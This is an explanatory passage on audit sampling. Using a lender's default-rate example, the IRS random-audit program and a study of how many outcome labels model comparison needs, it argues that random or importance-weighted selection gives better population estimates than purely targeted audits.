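A random sample also provides information about the people outside it, which the table of cells does not show. Suppose a lender a hundred times larger has 20,000 unfunded flagged applicants in group A. If it funds 500 of them at random and 150 default, the default rate for all 20,000 is between about 26% and 34%, with 95% confidence and no assumption about Γ. If its officers choose the 500 instead and 150 default, the default rate among the other 19,500 is limited only by the assumed range of 20% to 40%. The range for all 20,000 is then 20.3% to 39.8%, almost as wide as before.

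In Mansouri's comparison of 61% with 16%, the 16% understates the benefit of random collection, especially in large populations. The calculation keeps the original limits on every outcome that the audit did not reveal, even when the audit chose people at random. Mansouri notes that randomisation can identify more.

According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service's National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The agency's operational audits instead target returns likely to yield money. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore known problem areas, and the number of random audits had been falling. But if the agency relied on targeted audits alone, it would learn little about evasion among the returns it considers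 safe.

One budget can serve both aims if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the riskier or more uncertain cases have a higher one. The auditor then weights each audited case by one over its chance, as with funded applicants, except that here the chances are known exactly. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that when a cheap automatic score exists for every case and an audit reveals the true value, the best chance of selection rises with the expected size of the score's error.

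Suppose the score is almost always right for 900 of 1,000 cases and unreliable for the other 100, and the budget allows 100 audits. A uniform sample would use about 90 of them on cases where the score is almost always right. Using nearly all the audits on the 100 unreliable cases instead cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10. The largest possible factor is about one over the audit rate, so targeting can help most when audits are rare.

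An auditor choosing between two models can stop collecting outcomes once the remaining ones cannot change the winner. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives an exact test of this condition that works whatever order the outcomes arrive in. The test sets every remaining outcome to the value that most favours the rival and checks whether the leader still wins. Only cases where the models disagree can matter if the measure is accuracy, but cases where they agree can matter too if the measure also depends on how confident each model is.

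Kuboyama compared models by a measure of this second kind in 108 conditions on nine datasets. In 96 of them, reading 20% of the outcomes was not enough to determine which model to choose. On average, it took 56% to 57% of the outcomes, even for an auditor who knew in advance which ones to read.

In the loan example, the lender would also need many outcomes to prove with no assumptions that the rule catches more of group A's defaulters than the officers do. It would have to fund the 200 refused unflagged applicants until 181 of them had repaid, leaving fewer than 20 possible defaulters. A random sample gives a good answer with far fewer loans. If the lender funded 100 of the 200 at random and 5 defaulted, the rule would almost certainly catch more defaulters than the officers, because a group with 20 defaulters would produce 5 or fewer in such a sample only about 2% of the time.
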